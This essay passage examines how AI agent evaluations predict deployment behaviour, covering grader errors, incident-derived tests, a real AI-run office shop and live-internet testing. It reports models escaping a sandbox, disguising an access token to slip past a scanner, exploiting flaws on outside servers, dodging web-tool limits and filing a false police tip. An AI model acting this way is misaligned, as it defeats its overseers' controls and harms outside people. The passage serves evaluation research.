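The same graders produce both the forecast and the measured outcome, so their errors can make a bad forecast look accurate. If the airline's judge relies on the agent's closing messages, the replay may predict an 80% success rate and the judge may find the same rate in real calls, even though payment records show that only 70% of customers got the right amount.

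False alarms can also make forecasts of rare behaviors look more accurate than they are. Suppose a team expects 10 wrongful payments per 100,000 calls and the true number is 20, so the forecast is off by a factor of 2. If the judge also wrongly flags 50 clean calls per 100,000 in both the forecast and the outcome data, the team will compare a forecast of about 60 with an outcome of about 70, and the error will appear to be a factor of 1.17. Checking a sample of labels by hand would expose this. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports on its models, but comparing the forecast with the outcome doesn't test them again. Several of the graders also depend on the model's reasoning to reveal its intentions. If a future model's reasoning stopped revealing them, the forecast and the measured outcome would both fall and could still agree.

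Old prefixes can't show how people will use something new. If the previous refund agent couldn't rebook flights, customers will soon have stopped asking it to, and few of its conversations will contain that request. A new agent that can rebook flights will get many such requests, along with problems that no replay has tested. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results with old prefixes come from a series of similar models and don't show that the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do.

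The prefixes also contain the old model's replies, and the replay stops after one new reply. It doesn't show how a customer reacts to a colder refusal, or whether an agent that gives in once gives in more easily the next time. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but that may not hold for agents that work alone for days.

### Failures on long tasks

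OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behavior in an internal model built to work for very long periods. Existing evaluations had missed the behavior, which appeared only when employees began using the model. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and posted the results on GitHub.

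In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Each step might look harmless to a grader that reads one action at a time. The researchers also found that the model remembered its instructions less well as a session went on, which would be hard to see in a single replayed reply.

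OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. To test these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and reviewers judged the rest to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

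Evaluations built from incidents have an advantage over invented ones because they test failures that have already happened. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations also led to safer behavior in real use, but gives no rates. The replays are weaker evidence than they may appear, because the team couldn't rebuild the environments exactly and a model that misbehaved once may not do so again even without new safeguards. Replaying the same sessions several times with the safeguards off would show how much of the improvement was luck.

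These evaluations also cover only failures that have already occurred. If the airline turns last year's ten worst refund errors into tests and fixes the agent until it passes them all, it will know those ten errors are less likely, but not how often new ones occur, because it chose the tests from known failures and then fixed the agent to pass them. It still needs a fresh random sample of calls to estimate that rate.

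### A simulated shop and a real one

Few tests of agents have a direct counterpart in the physical world, but Vending-Bench comes close to having one. In this simulation, built by Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending-machine business. According to IntuitionLabs, leading models made thousands of dollars on average, compared with $844 for a human, but their results varied greatly between runs and some runs failed completely.

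To see how the simulated work carried over to a real business, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop lost money. Customers talked Claude into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude announced a plan to end discounts, then resumed them within days.

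This comparison can't show that Vending-Bench overstates what models can do. The IntuitionLabs profit figures are for other models, including Grok-4, and nobody forecast the profit of Sonnet 3.7's shop. The shop was also a single run, and simulated results for this kind of business vary widely. Its customers were employees of an AI company who immediately tried to make it misbehave. A fair test would use the same model and scaffold in simulation and deployment, predict the shop's profit in advance, and open several shops.

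Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the shop's second phase, shows how much the scaffold matters. With newer models, better tools and a requirement to research prices and delivery times before answering, the shop lost money in few weeks. The agent was still easy to fool. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on the name of the shop's new chief executive, and the agent ended up announcing that an employee had been elected to run the business.

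The chief executive was a second agent meant to impose discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes the chief executive's weaknesses partly to both agents using the same underlying model. The same problem could arise if an airline used a copy of its refund agent to approve the first copy's refunds, or if one model played both roles in a simulation, because the second copy may find the first one's mistakes reasonable.

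### The cost of testing on live systems

Testing on real systems removes the need to simulate tools, but the agent's mistakes then affect real people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on outside servers, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the known effects minimal, but it briefed the White House and notified each agency.

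Claude sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police during a test with an incomplete list of prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account, in which the testers had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The police marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

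Such actions can also be difficult to find afterward. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. The search had left out some tests that also turned out to have internet access, and these contained a fourth case, from seven months earlier. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

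Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute used to enable internet access deliberately in its hacking tests and has also stopped. These decisions protect outsiders, but they make the results depend more on how closely simulated websites and tools match real ones.

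As an intermediate step, the airline could run a trial on live calls in which the new agent reads the real booking and proposes a decision, while a member of staff talks to the customer and issues any refund. The team would file its forecast before the trial, then compare the agent's proposals with the decisions that the payment rules required. This tests the agent on real requests and records without letting it pay anyone. It doesn't test how the agent handles an argument, because the customer never talks to it. The team would therefore still need a small, closely watched release before relying on the forecast for ordinary calls.
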